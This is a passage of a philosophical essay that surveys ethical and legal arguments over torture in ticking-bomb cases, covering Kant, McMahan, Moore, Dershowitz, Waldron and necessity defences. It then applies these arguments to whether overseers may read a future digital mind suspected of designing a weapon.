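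Kantian ethics is the exception. Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and an interrogator who tortures a captive for information does exactly that. Allhoff accepts this and uses it against Kant:

1. If Kantian ethics is true, torture is wrong in the ticking-bomb case.
2. Torture is not wrong in the ticking-bomb case.
3. Therefore Kantian ethics is false.

The argument is valid, and most Kantians would grant the first premise. Allhoff defends the second in two ways. It may be self-evident, in which case we must reject any theory that contradicts it. Or it may be one judgment among many that we try to reconcile with our principles, giving up whichever we trust least. He thinks anyone should trust this judgment about the ticking bomb more than any general theory, especially if millions or billions of people would die and the torture could be fairly mild.

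Opponents of utilitarianism also use this method when they ask whether a surgeon may kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. The example can count against the theory even if no surgeon has ever faced that choice. A Kantian who relies on it therefore can't dismiss the ticking-bomb case as unrealistic.

But a Kantian can deny the second premise, and Allhoff has little to say in reply. He suspects such a critic of being "intellectually disingenuous" and admits that his argument will not persuade anyone who disagrees. The survey of theories gives him less support than it seems to, because some theories of rights refuse to trade one violation against another, some contract theories might reject torture, and some utilitarians believe in rules without exceptions. Allhoff answers all of these with the argument he uses against Kant, so his case depends almost entirely on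 the second premise.

The premise is still very plausible when billions of lives are at stake. It counts against any theory that forbids torture whatever the consequences, but it does not show that a government should permit it. Allhoff says he is not equipped to judge when torture would be justified in the real world.

### The victim's dignity

The German constitutional lawyer Winfried Brugger based his case for an exception on human dignity, the same principle that the Frankfurt court used to reject one. Article 1 of the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to respect and protect it. Torturing a kidnapper violates the duty to respect his dignity, but the police also fail in their duty to protect the child's dignity if they let the child suffocate in a box they could have found. Brugger concluded that when the law cannot protect both the victim's dignity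 and the kidnapper's, it should side with the victim.

*Justifying Defensive Torture* (Steinhoff, 2009) reports a more radical conclusion by Volker Erb, another German lawyer. Erb argues that if torture is the only way left to save the child, a treaty that forbids it violates the child's dignity, and Germany's constitution would then make the treaty void in Germany.

The Frankfurt judges who convicted Daschner took the opposite view of the same article. They pointed out that the constitution puts dignity first and mentions the right to life only in Article 2. Its framers remembered the Nazi state and wanted to ensure that no German government would again treat a person as something to extract information from. Yet Ward, Johnstone and Clucas (2009), in *Torture: Moral Absolutes and Ambiguities*, note that the court left "theoretical borderline cases" undecided, because it thought the police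 in Frankfurt still had other options.

Brugger's argument resembles Greer's claim that the kidnapper and the child both had rights under Article 3. Mavronicola's answer to Greer, that a duty to protect someone extends only to lawful means, applies here too. Brugger has stronger textual support than Greer, because the German constitution states the duties to respect and to protect in the same sentence. But that sentence does not rank the two duties, so Brugger has to rank them himself.

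His reasoning also doesn't depend on there being many victims, since one child's dignity is enough. If the state owed this kind of protection to everyone in the child's position, police would have to consider torture in ordinary kidnappings, not only when a city is in danger.

### Self-defence and liability

Greer pointed out that police may shoot a kidnapper if that is the only way to save a hostage. Steinhoff argues that torture can satisfy the same rules of self-defence, which also cover defending other people.

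Under section 32 of the German criminal code, a person may do what is necessary to avert a present, unlawful attack. A child locked in a box is still under attack, even after the police have arrested the kidnapper. The defender must choose the least harmful of the means that are equally likely to work, but may use harsher ones if the mild ones fail. If nothing better is left, the defender may try something that will probably fail. German law does not require strict proportionality, and rules out only extreme cases such as shooting a thief who is running off with an apple.

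Steinhoff then compares torture with killing. He thinks most people would rather endure fifteen minutes of extreme pain than die. If the police may kill an attacker to save a child, it is hard to see why they may not do something he would prefer to death. He also cites a German case from 1988 in which police beat a kidnapper until he told them where a child was, and found the child alive in a wooden box.

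In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, McMahan uses the idea of liability to reach a similar conclusion. A person who is morally responsible for a wrongful threat is liable to any harm that is necessary to avert it. They have lost their right against that harm, so inflicting it does not wrong them.

McMahan thinks people misunderstand why torture would be permissible in the ticking-bomb case because so many lives are at stake. He asks us to imagine a captured terrorist whose subordinates are torturing one innocent person. The police can find the victim only by torturing the terrorist more severely than the subordinates are torturing the victim. A utilitarian who counted only the suffering of these two people would have to refuse. McMahan thinks the torture could still be permissible, because the terrorist has made it unavoidable that someone will suffer.

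In another of McMahan's examples, a government agent is torturing a prisoner on a small island. The prisoner's friends are on the shore, an hour away by boat. They have rifles and a device that can disable the agent from a distance by causing him agony without injuring him. Most people would let them shoot the agent if there were no other way to stop him. An hour of agony is less bad for him than death, so McMahan concludes that they may use the device and must choose it over a rifle.

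This is a strong objection to anyone who accepts killing in self-defence but rejects all torture. It applies less directly to interrogation, because the device stops the agent, as a bullet would, whereas an interrogator needs the captive to do something. McMahan accepts that using a person is generally harder to justify than stopping one, but he denies that it is always wrong. If it were, a bomber could escape liability by hiding the bomb before the police arrived.

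The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further objections. The first is that killing an attacker removes the threat, while torture only produces an answer, which may be false or come too late. The second is that if an attack is imminent there is no time for torture, and if it isn't there is time to try something else. The first difference is real, but it is a difference in the chance of success, and self-defence allows people to take poor chances when they have no better ones. The second objection doesn't cover a child with a few hours of air left, and the encyclopedia accepts that a few exceptional cases like this could occur.

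A more serious difficulty is that liability depends on the facts, which the police may not know. Gäfgen was guilty of murder, but harming him on 1 October could not have saved Jakob, so on McMahan's definition he was not liable to be harmed. McMahan discusses a similar case, in which police torture a known terrorist over a plot that turns out not to exist. He thinks they wrong the terrorist, but less gravely than they would wrong an innocent person, because the terrorist's own conduct made their mistake reasonable. Much the same is true of Gäfgen, who had pretended that Jakob was alive.

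The argument gives much less support for reading a future digital mind that is only suspected of designing weapons, because its overseers could not cite its guilt as a reason to read it.

Neither philosopher wants the state to organise torture. Steinhoff opposes training torturers. McMahan wants an absolute legal ban because almost everyone who has used torture has used it on innocent people for unjust ends. He would rather deny a necessity defence to the rare justified torturer than let all the others hope for one.

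### Threshold deontology

Liability cannot justify torturing an innocent person. The legal philosopher Michael Moore imagined a nuclear device at 42nd Street in New York that he could find only by torturing the bomber's innocent child. His answer was still "I torture", as Ward, Johnstone and Clucas quote it.

Moore is a deontologist, meaning he thinks some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. He reconciles this with his answer through threshold deontology, the view that a moral prohibition holds until the harm it would allow passes some very high level. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who treated rights as strict limits on what anyone may do, left room for a similar idea. In a footnote that Allhoff cites, he left open whether those limits would still hold in cases of "catastrophic moral horror."

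Let n be the number of people who will die unless someone tortures the captive, and let T be the threshold. The simplest version of the view is then:

- If n < T, torture is forbidden.
- If n ≥ T, torture is permitted.

Suppose T is 1,000. If a bomb will kill 999 people in an office building, the police may not torture the captive, even though all 999 will die. If it will kill 50,000 people in a stadium, they may. A utilitarian would set the threshold far lower, perhaps at a single life, while for an absolutist no number is high enough. (The formula treats n as known, which it would not be if the weapon were only suspected.)

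Moore does not say what T is, and he doubts that anyone can. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander attacked the view on this point in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), asking why the threshold should be T and not T minus one. If saving 1,000 lives justifies torture, it is hard to believe that saving 999 does not.

One reply is that the threshold is vague, as many ordinary distinctions are. Some men are bald and others are not, though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Vagueness explains why the threshold has no sharp edge, but not why it lies somewhere near 1,000 rather than near fifty or a million, and Moore gives no method for working that out.

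Alexander's other objection is that the arrival of one more person can remove the captive's protection. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives. With 999 people in the building, the captive has complete protection from torture. If a cleaner then arrives for a shift, the police may torture the captive, even though the captive has done nothing new and the cleaner's life is worth no more than anyone else's. An officer who needed one more person to reach the threshold could even send a constable into the building.

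A defender can answer that all the lives counted from the start. Suppose that the captive's protection weighs as much as 999 lives, so that torture is permissible only when more than 999 people are at risk. The cleaner, as the thousandth person, then adds just enough weight to outweigh that protection. This explains how one more life can matter so much, but it makes the captive's right one more quantity to weigh, and the theory then differs from utilitarianism mainly in how much weight it gives to torture. If the first 999 lives count for nothing, however, it is hard to see how one more could make torture permissible.

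Alexander's objections show that threshold deontology lacks a satisfactory explanation of its threshold, but Moore may still be right about 42nd Street. Someone can be more certain that a whole city outweighs one person's torture than of any theory of why.

Moore would have the law ban all torture of innocent people without announcing a threshold for exceptions. He would expect officials to break the ban in a true catastrophe, and let the courts show mercy afterwards. Ward, Johnstone and Clucas suggest that one could read the Frankfurt court's lenient sentences as the result of such a rule, which the judges kept secret for fear that officers would misuse it. This system depends on keeping secret what the courts will tolerate.

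### Torture warrants

Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, objected to that kind of concealment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he proposed allowing American judges to issue torture warrants. He predicted that officials who believed a captive could prevent a mass killing would use torture whatever the law said. He argued that the real choice was therefore between torture in secret and torture that someone had openly authorised.

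The procedure would resemble an application for a search warrant:

1. Before using any force, the officials holding the suspect apply to a judge.
2. They show that they need information immediately to save lives.
3. They also show probable cause, the American standard for a search, to believe that the suspect has the information and is withholding it.
4. The judge refuses, or authorises a method that causes pain but does not kill.
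5. Prosecutors may not use the suspect's answers to convict the suspect.

Dershowitz thought requiring a judge's approval would reduce the amount of torture, though he admitted that he could not prove it. Officials would have to convince a judge outside their own agency, who would turn down weak applications. Records would also show who had asked for the torture and who had approved it, so senior officials could not blame their subordinates.

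Probable cause is a much lower standard of proof than the argument for an exception requires. In the ticking-bomb case, the police know they have the right person. Probable cause requires only reasonable grounds to think so, and judges who grant search warrants on that basis sometimes send the police to the wrong house.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard scholar who has written on torture and pain, replied that the ban already does what Dershowitz wants the warrant to do. An official who is certain that a city is about to be destroyed can break the law and defend that decision in court. The risk of punishment makes officials question how certain they are. A warrant would remove that pressure, because the judge would have taken over the responsibility.

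Judges would probably not be strict. They would hear such applications in a hurry, mostly from one side, knowing that people might die if they refused. Luban argued that judges tend to share the outlook of the society around them, and that a government in favour of torture would appoint judges who agreed with it. If he is right, judges would approve torture more readily as the public grew more afraid, which would weaken Dershowitz's safeguard.

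Luban also shared Shue's worry about training, since a state that issued warrants would need instructors, and doctors willing to assist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with police marksmen, a specialist job with its own training and procedures that police forces created once the law let them kill to save lives. The specialist Daschner sent for was a martial arts trainer. Ward, Johnstone and Clucas ask whether, if he had tortured Gäfgen and the courts had cleared him, he would not have started to prepare for the next case, and perhaps to teach a few colleagues in case he was away.

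Once people hold such jobs, torture can become routine. Luban and others describe a culture in which interrogators who may torture in emergencies begin to do so in other cases. We can check this prediction against the history of authorised coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that institutions are slow to change course, so a government that had created a torture service would struggle to abolish it.

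Dershowitz was right that a ban does not stop officials from torturing people in secret. But his remedy, torture warrants, depends on those officials going to a judge, and the ones with the weakest evidence would have the most reason not to. Warrants might bring the strongest cases into the open and leave the rest secret.

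## The case for keeping the ban without exception

Most critics of torture warrants wanted the law to keep forbidding torture in every case. They defended three claims that people often confuse: that torture is always morally wrong, that the law should never permit it, and that an official who tortures anyway may still be excused.

One can hold some of these claims without the others. McMahan thinks it could be right to torture the bomber, but that the law should still forbid it. Ambos denies that torture is ever justified, but would sometimes excuse the torturer. *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture*, by the political theorist Mayerfeld (2008), argues that the reasons for an absolute legal ban also support an absolute moral one.

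### Whether torture is always morally wrong

The usual starting point is Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means, but the rule alone doesn't explain what sets torture apart. A court that jails a witness for refusing to testify also uses that person to get information, and few people think this violates an absolute right. The philosopher David Sussman argues that torture is different because it turns people against themselves. The pain comes from the victim's own body, so a victim who gives in can feel like an accomplice. Someone in unbearable pain can hardly decide anything, whereas a jailed witness can still weigh prison against loyalty to a friend and then decide.

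Ben Juratowitch, whose conclusion Mayerfeld shares, defends the absolute ban by appealing to both autonomy and dignity. Torture violates autonomy because the torturer makes a defenceless person suffer in order to break their will. It violates dignity because the torturer exploits that suffering, which reduces the victim to a "suffering instrument of the torturer". Torture does this to guilty victims too, so on this view even a terrorist cannot forfeit the protection.

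Steinhoff argued that killing is worse than torture. Ambos replies to arguments of this kind that torture always violates human dignity, while killing does not always do so. A captive who breaks under torture is forced to serve the enemy, which does not happen to a soldier shot dead in battle. Mayerfeld doubts that anyone can rank the two harms. Many people have feared torture more than death, and torturers often take precautions to stop their captives from killing themselves.

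McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, complained that Juratowitch's notion of dignity was "unexplicated". He later made a similar complaint about Albie Sachs, a South African judge whom the apartheid security police had tortured, and who said that there are some things human beings don't do to each other. McMahan pointed out that defenders of apartheid could have said the same about living as equals with black people. The objection is fair to the word "dignity" alone, but Juratowitch does say what he means by it, and two of McMahan's own examples can test that meaning.

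In one case, the captured terrorist develops agonising kidney stones before anyone has touched him. The agents have a painkiller but refuse to give it to him until he reveals where the bomb is. In the other, the location is written on a piece of paper in a safe. The noise of cutting the safe open will burst the eardrums of the terrorist in the next room, leaving him deaf and in severe pain for days. This is worse for him than the torture that would have made him talk.

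Juratowitch argues that the agents must give the man the painkiller, because withholding it would use his suffering to break his will, but that they may cut open the safe, because his suffering plays no part in getting the answer. McMahan doubts that either distinction matters when the man is responsible for the bomb. Juratowitch's conclusion about the safe is fairly easy to accept, since many people think it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, but the conclusion about the painkiller is much harder to accept if a city is at stake.

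McMahan also argues that, under an absolute prohibition, the people who waterboarded the journalist Christopher Hitchens did wrong, even though he had asked them to do it so that he could write about it. This objection is weaker, because an absolutist can limit the prohibition to torture without consent, as McMahan does for the legal ban.

McMahan's theory of liability is a bigger problem for absolutists, because it implies that torturing the bomber would not wrong him. Mayerfeld replies that no one is so bad as to be liable to torture. Terrorists often believe that God or loyalty to their friends requires the attack, and he thinks people misled in this way deserve some pity as well as anger. He also asks whether an Iraqi could have tortured a senior American officer in 2003 to find out which districts to evacuate, since the planners of the invasion knew it would kill many civilians. McMahan's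 theory seems to imply that this could have been permissible if the war was unjust and there was no other way, because it bases liability on responsibility for a wrongful threat, not on who counts as a terrorist. This implication is uncomfortable but consistent, and the example is a stronger objection to people who would apply the theory only to their enemies.

The dignity argument explains why torture is worse than the pain alone would make it, but it does not show that nothing could ever outweigh that wrong. Someone who believes that nothing could has to accept the loss of a city, as the philosopher Alan Gewirth was prepared to do in a nuclear case. Defenders of the legal ban do not have to hold that belief.

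### Hypothetical cases as a guide to law

Shue conceded in 1978 that torture would be permissible if every detail of the ticking-bomb story were true, but denied that this was a reason to change the law. Chesterman (2007), in *Secrets and Lies*, quotes Shue's mocking account of those details. In the story, the suspect really did plant the device, and it is wired correctly. The prime minister and the chief justice are following events, and a priest and a doctor are in the room. Nobody rapes the captive, and the captive does not have a heart attack or go mad before talking. Shue called the gap between such stories and real events "further reason why the existing prohibitions against torture should remain" (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2009). He wanted to strengthen those prohibitions by making torture an international crime.

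In a later article, Shue described two ways the ticking-bomb story improves on reality. It adds good features that real cases lack, such as certainty that the captive knows where the bomb is, which he called idealisation. It also leaves out bad features that real cases have, such as a staff of trained torturers who will use their skills elsewhere, which he called abstraction. A legislator who relies on the story would therefore overestimate the benefits of an exception and underestimate its harms.

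Kim Lane Scheppele's *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* (2005) questions the certainty that the ticking-bomb story assumes. The interrogators in the story know almost everything about the plot except where the bomb is and how to defuse it. Real interrogators usually have only vague information, and they may be tempted to torture someone to learn whether there is a threat at all. Kleinig argues in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants* that the story's conditions may rule out every actual case of torture if read strictly, but let in many other cases if read loosely.

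McMahan defends the use of hypothetical cases. They work like controlled experiments, because they remove details that might distract us from the one we want to test. To test whether intentions matter morally, for instance, a philosopher can imagine two people who make the same movements with the same results, only one of whom intends the harm, a pair that history is unlikely to supply. McMahan thinks the ticking-bomb case is more realistic than most examples in moral philosophy, and he notes that nobody seems to have objected when Walzer, who dislikes fanciful examples, used an early version of it.

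Sachs told a conference that it would be "horrific" to discuss torture through imaginary situations, and described his own treatment instead. McMahan imagines a version of that story in which the victim was an apartheid jailer, whom someone beat and kept awake to find the keys to cells where prisoners were being tortured. McMahan would react quite differently to the jailer's suffering. He concludes that Sachs's account moves us because Sachs was innocent and his captors served an unjust cause, not because the events really happened.

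McMahan is right that ticking-bomb cases can test the principle that torture is always wrong, and they seriously challenge it. But because these cases assume that officials make no mistakes, they cannot show legislators how often officials will make them, and McMahan does not claim that they can. He and Shue both conclude that the law should ban torture without exception.

Mayerfeld and McMahan still differ over whether philosophers should keep discussing the ticking-bomb case. Mayerfeld fears that people forget to put back the real-life complications it leaves out. *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (Luban 2005) cites a November 2001 newspaper survey in which 32 per cent of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects. When Dershowitz asked his audiences about a ticking bomb, nearly everyone raised a hand in favour. These were different people answering different questions, but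 the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the agreement comes from the case's stipulations. McMahan, by contrast, thinks opponents of torture will look naive if they deny what seems obvious to almost everyone, so they should grant the point and explain why it has little to do with policy.

### What an exception would do to the law

Liberals traditionally associated torture with tyrants, who used it to terrorise their subjects and extract confessions. Luban argues that the ticking-bomb story removes this association by making the torturer a conscientious public servant who hates the job, does it once and saves a city. But a government that permits torture needs the institution that Shue described. It has to write guidelines on who may be tortured, which methods interrogators may use and for how long. Officials under pressure for results then apply those guidelines to many people.

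This is a strong argument against warrants and any statute that lists exceptions. It is weaker against letting a court show mercy to one official who had no training and no orders, because no institution has to exist for that to happen.

Waldron wrote *Torture and Positive Law* (2004) in response to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and to memoranda in which American government lawyers tried to narrow the legal meaning of torture. He argues that the ban is a "legal archetype", a rule that stands for the purpose of a whole area of law, which here is to keep the law from ruling people through brutality. Lawyers use the ban as a fixed point in arguments about coerced confessions, beatings in prison or cruel punishments, and the closer a practice comes to torture, the stronger the case against it. If torture were sometimes lawful, a government could defend each lesser cruelty by pointing out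 that the law already allowed something worse.

Waldron also thinks it wrong to ask exactly how much pain an interrogator may cause before it counts as torture. *Pain and Powerlessness* explains this by comparing tax law, where honest people may go right up to the limit, with domestic violence, where nobody has any business asking where the limit is. The American lawyers asked this about torture in a Justice Department memorandum of August 2002, which Chesterman quotes, and defined physical torture as only pain as intense as that of organ failure or death. Waldron's argument implies that asking the question damages the ban whether or not an interrogator ever acts on the answer.

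The legal theorist Osiel (2012), in *Is Torture Uniquely Degrading?*, finds it odd that Waldron rests an uncontroversial reading of existing law on the philosophy of Ronald Dworkin. A more basic problem for Waldron is that legal systems already combine restraint with considerable violence. American courts uphold death sentences and still exclude confessions that police have beaten out of suspects, so one brutal practice evidently need not undermine every rule against brutality. Waldron could answer that torture is special because lawyers use it as the limit and have never used execution that way. His argument would then be a prediction about what happens to other rules once torture is allowed, and it would need evidence from states that have made exceptions to the ban.

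Waldron's argument does not conflict with McMahan's, since Waldron is writing about law and, on Osiel's account, admits that torture may be morally defensible in the most extreme circumstances. McMahan supports the legal ban because nearly all torture has been unjust, and this argument does not depend on Waldron's idea of an archetype. He suggests that a similar argument could support bans on executions, preventive wars and the deliberate killing of civilians in war.

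### Mayerfeld's reading of the evidence

Mayerfeld says the long history of counter-terrorism contains no verified case of torture stopping a ticking bomb, or even anything close to one. He relies heavily on *Torture and Democracy*, a history by the political scientist Darius Rejali, who found no ordinary French soldier in Algiers who reported personally stopping a bomb through timely interrogation. Mayerfeld distrusts most success stories because they come from officials who want to defend what they did.

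Dershowitz supported his case for torture warrants by citing a plot to blow up eleven American airliners. Philippine police tortured a suspect in 1995, and he admitted the plot after 67 days. But the police had already seized computer files describing the plot when they arrested him. According to the newspaper reports Mayerfeld cites, a threat to hand him over to Israel finally made him talk.

Even a true story of torture revealing a bomb's location can mislead, because once the captive has talked, it seems obvious that the interrogators had the right person. Before that, they may have been no surer of this captive than of several others they tortured who knew nothing.

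Mayerfeld's evidence leaves out kidnappings. Steinhoff cites a German case from 1988 in which a beating led police to a child who was still alive. This case counts against Mayerfeld's broader conclusion that no exception could cover a real case, though it does not refute what he says about terrorism. Secrecy might also hide some cases in which torture worked, although governments have been quick to announce the successes they thought they had.

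Mayerfeld also argues that torture would be a grave wrong unless the interrogators were as certain of the captive's guilt as he is that Helsinki lies north of Athens. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would not be enough, he says, because courts that use it still convict innocent people. McMahan replies that a person who kills in self-defence can also be mistaken about the attacker, yet nobody concludes that such killing is always wrong. He accepts that the risk of error is usually much greater with torture but calls this a difference of degree. McMahan seems right, because if police may shoot someone on strong but imperfect evidence, the danger of harming an innocent person cannot by itself explain why torture requires certainty.

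Mayerfeld argues more convincingly that real ticking bombs are so rare that anyone who believes they face one is probably wrong. Suppose, for example, that interrogators question 10,000 suspects, only one of whom knows about a bomb that is about to go off. The interrogators always recognise that person, but they also wrongly conclude that 1 per cent of the others know about such a bomb. They will then believe in about 101 ticking-bomb cases, of which 100 are false. Fear and anger would raise the error rate.

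The result depends on how good the evidence is. If the interrogators made this mistake with only one suspect in 100,000, they would be right about ten times out of eleven. Mayerfeld considers someone who watches a terrorist lock a bomb around a child's neck and knows that only the terrorist has the combination. He accepts that a moral exception would have to be about as narrow as that. The argument therefore gives a nervous official with thin evidence good reason to distrust a feeling of certainty, but it does not show that torture is wrong for the rare person who really knows.

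Mayerfeld nevertheless thinks the legal ban cannot survive for long without a moral one, because people will take permission to break the law in exceptional cases as an instruction to break it. He quotes James Marks, a retired American general, who told CNN that torture should be illegal as a policy but that he would "stick a knife in somebody's thigh in a heartbeat" to save a soldier or stop a bomb. Mayerfeld adds that human rights law bases the ban on the equal dignity of all people, so denying the ban's moral basis changes the law itself.

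The general is a good example of the danger. But a belief can have harmful effects and still be true, and McMahan insists that soldiers who may one day face such a choice need to know when disobeying the law would be right. Mayerfeld has given philosophers a reason to be careful about publicizing the exception, but he has not shown that no exception exists.

### Dirty hands and official disobedience

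Walzer's politician orders the torture of the rebel leader while believing that it is wrong, and Walzer thinks he is right both to give the order and to believe it wrong. A utilitarian would tell the politician that he has nothing to feel guilty about if he has calculated the consequences correctly. Walzer thinks that guilt is how we recognise a moral politician, because someone who felt none would give the next order too easily. He compares the politician with the Russian revolutionaries in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for their cause and accept execution as their punishment. The problem, as Walzer saw, is that there is usually nobody to punish a politician.

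McMahan's distinction between two kinds of justification helps explain how an act can be both right and wrong without contradiction. If the police torture an innocent person because the alternative is far worse, they override a right that the person still has, so they wrong that person and owe them something afterwards. If they torture someone who is liable, there is no right left to override. The idea of dirty hands therefore makes sense when the victim is innocent. In Walzer's own case, McMahan would say that the rebel leader is responsible for the bombs and that the politician has done less wrong than he thinks.

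Christopher Finlay, whom McMahan cites, reverses Walzer's account. Finlay argues that if morality grows out of sympathy, as David Hume thought, then our sympathy for the people near the bombs makes torture morally required, and the objection to torture comes from the political principles that keep society in order.

The law professor Oren Gross tried to supply the judgment that Walzer's politician escapes. His proposal, which he set out in 2004 as an alternative to Dershowitz's warrants, has four parts:

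1. The law bans all torture, and nobody can authorise it in advance.
2. An official who believes that only torture will prevent a catastrophe may decide to break the law.
3. The official then discloses openly what happened and why.
4. The public, directly or through its representatives, condemns the act or ratifies it.

Condemnation could mean dismissal, prosecution, a lawsuit or impeachment. A legislature could ratify the act by granting immunity, or a president could do so by issuing a pardon. Congress did something similar for a naval captain who had broken a law on trade with France. After he lost in the Supreme Court in 1804, Congress repaid his fines and expenses with interest.

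Gross wants officials to have to act without knowing how the public would respond. He quotes the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, who accepted that only extraordinary circumstances would lead anyone to take such a risk and added, "that's the point." Gross admits that he may be trying to have his cake and eat it, since he supports an absolute ban partly because he believes it will not be absolute in practice. He thinks most people expect officials to torture in a true catastrophe and hope that they will. Froomkin's *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004) quotes that passage and calls the last part worrying.

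Chesterman objects on practical grounds that an official who discloses torture is confessing to a crime, and is unlikely to do so without some assurance of approval. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure can warn their enemies and damage their reputation. After 2001 the United States used harsh interrogation, secret detention and warrantless wiretapping, and the public learned about these programmes mostly from journalists and lawsuits.

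It is also hard to tell when the public has ratified an act of torture. Neither George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 nor the Democrats' win in 2006 was a vote on interrogation. Prosecutors and presidents could decide more clearly, but they belong to the branch of government most likely to have ordered the torture.

Daschner, who recorded his own order and stood trial for it, came surprisingly close to Gross's ideal official. But by the time of his trial he knew that Jakob was dead, and it is unclear how the public would have reacted if the boy had been alive. Chesterman expects ratification to depend on whether the captive really knew where the bomb was, but the official could act only on a belief about that, so Gross's system would reward luck as well as judgment.

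### Necessity as an excuse

A court can also deal with the official under ordinary criminal law. According to Chesterman, a defendant who pleads necessity usually has to show that the act prevented a greater harm than it caused, that there was no reasonable alternative, and that the defendant had not created the danger. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, the test is whether the defendant believed the act to be necessary, so an official who tortured the wrong person might still have a defence.

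Necessity can be a justification, which makes an act lawful, or an excuse, which leaves the act unlawful but means the court does not blame the person who did it. The Model Penal Code treats necessity as a justification, so a successful plea would make the torture lawful, which the UN convention rules out. Ambos therefore argues that a torturer should at most have an excuse. The ban still binds the state, but a court may decide afterwards that an individual investigator who had to choose between a suspect's dignity and a victim's life does not deserve punishment.

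An excuse of this kind does not fit easily into existing law. Germany's statutory excuse of necessity covers only danger to the defendant, a relative or someone else close to them, so an officer who wanted to save a stranger's child would have to rely on an unwritten ground. Ambos also notes that in 2003 the UN Committee against Torture recommended that Belgium expressly forbid torturers to invoke necessity.

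The main danger is that officials will come to expect to be excused. Suppose the penalty for torture is ten years in prison and an interrogator thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the court will accept a plea of necessity. The expected sentence is then one year. If acceptance became certain, the ban would no longer deter anyone who could tell a plausible story about a bomb. The legal scholar David Dyzenhaus makes a similar objection to Gross, arguing that a frightened public is likely to approve of what officials have done and that officials will come to count on this approval.

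Courts are supposed to assess a necessity defence after the event, but American government lawyers used it to advise officials on how to act. In the August 2002 memorandum, written before any interrogator had faced trial, they advised that necessity could cover torture if an attack was likely and serious enough and officials were sufficiently sure that the prisoner had information. They predicted that any harm to the prisoner "would pale to insignificance" beside the harm avoided. Israel's Supreme Court also left the defence open to interrogators in 1999, when it ruled that they had no general authority to use force.

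Chesterman would rather convict the official and reduce the sentence. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked English sailors killed and ate a cabin boy after almost three weeks at sea. The judges rejected necessity as a defence and sentenced them to death, but Queen Victoria commuted the sentence to six months in prison. An English court also convicted Nigel Cox, a doctor who gave a lethal injection to a patient in uncontrollable pain, of attempted murder, but suspended his sentence. McMahan thinks an excuse or a lenient sentence may be the best that even a justified torturer should hope for.

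A conviction protects the ban better than an acquittal, because the court clearly declares the act a crime. But leniency can become predictable too, and Daschner's suspended fine may have led German police to expect it. Courts can keep the punishment uncertain only if such cases remain very rare or if they sometimes impose a severe sentence on someone who acted for good reasons. Evelyn Blaine, a commenter on Froomkin's post, accepted the severe sentence, arguing that an official might act justly in torturing someone and the state might still be right to punish the official, because the ban is worth more than fairness to one person.

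### Arguments that apply to any absolute rule

The dignity argument depends on what pain does to a person's will, and Waldron's depends on the torture ban's place in the law's resistance to brutality. Using either against a painless intrusion into the mind would require showing that the intrusion still breaks the will or brutalises people. Luban's argument applies more widely, because any practice that needs staff and guidelines can grow beyond its original purpose.

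The arguments about idealised cases, mistaken certainty and predictable excuses apply to any rule that officials might want to break in an emergency, since none of them depends on the act causing pain. The main argument on the other side also applies to any such rule. *On the Ethics of Torture*, a review of Steinhoff's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that he uses extravagant hypotheticals to attack every absolute ban on an act. For any act that seems always wrong, a philosopher can imagine a situation in which a reasonable person would have to allow it.

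Taken alone, the general arguments for a ban would also rule out letting police shoot to save a life. Officers who are allowed to do so sometimes make terrible mistakes, and some lie about them afterwards, yet few people want the law to forbid all shooting. McMahan treats torture differently because killing is often the only way to stop an attacker, whereas torture hardly ever is. An absolute rule against reading future digital minds would need a similar fact to support it. If reading were often the only way to discover a weapon in time, the rule would be harder to defend than the ban on torture.

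## The argument for reading a mind suspected of designing a weapon, and the case against

The argument for reading a future digital mind starts from the claim that reading might be the only way to discover a weapon in time:

1. Technology may one day let one person or a small group kill most of the people alive.
2. A digital mind could design such a weapon, and its overseers have credible evidence that this one may be doing so.
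3. Reading the mind would probably show whether it is.
4. Nothing less intrusive would show this in time.
5. If the mind has moral status, reading it infringes its privacy or its freedom of thought, but this wrong is far smaller than the harm the weapon might do.
6. It is permissible to infringe a right when that is the only way to avert a far greater harm.
7. The overseers may therefore read the mind.

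Different writers defend different premises, mostly while discussing other subjects. Utilitarians and threshold deontologists such as Moore already accept something like the sixth premise and apply it to torture. Anyone who thinks freedom of thought is absolute will reject it.

### Weapons that a few people could make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one only by luck.

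Bostrom's main example changes one fact of physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep the secret without telling them what it was. A government might have closed every physics department, but someone would eventually have worked it out, and nobody could have rid the world of glass and metal.

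Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

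Even a very small number of people willing to use a city-destroying weapon would be too many. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the penalty, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

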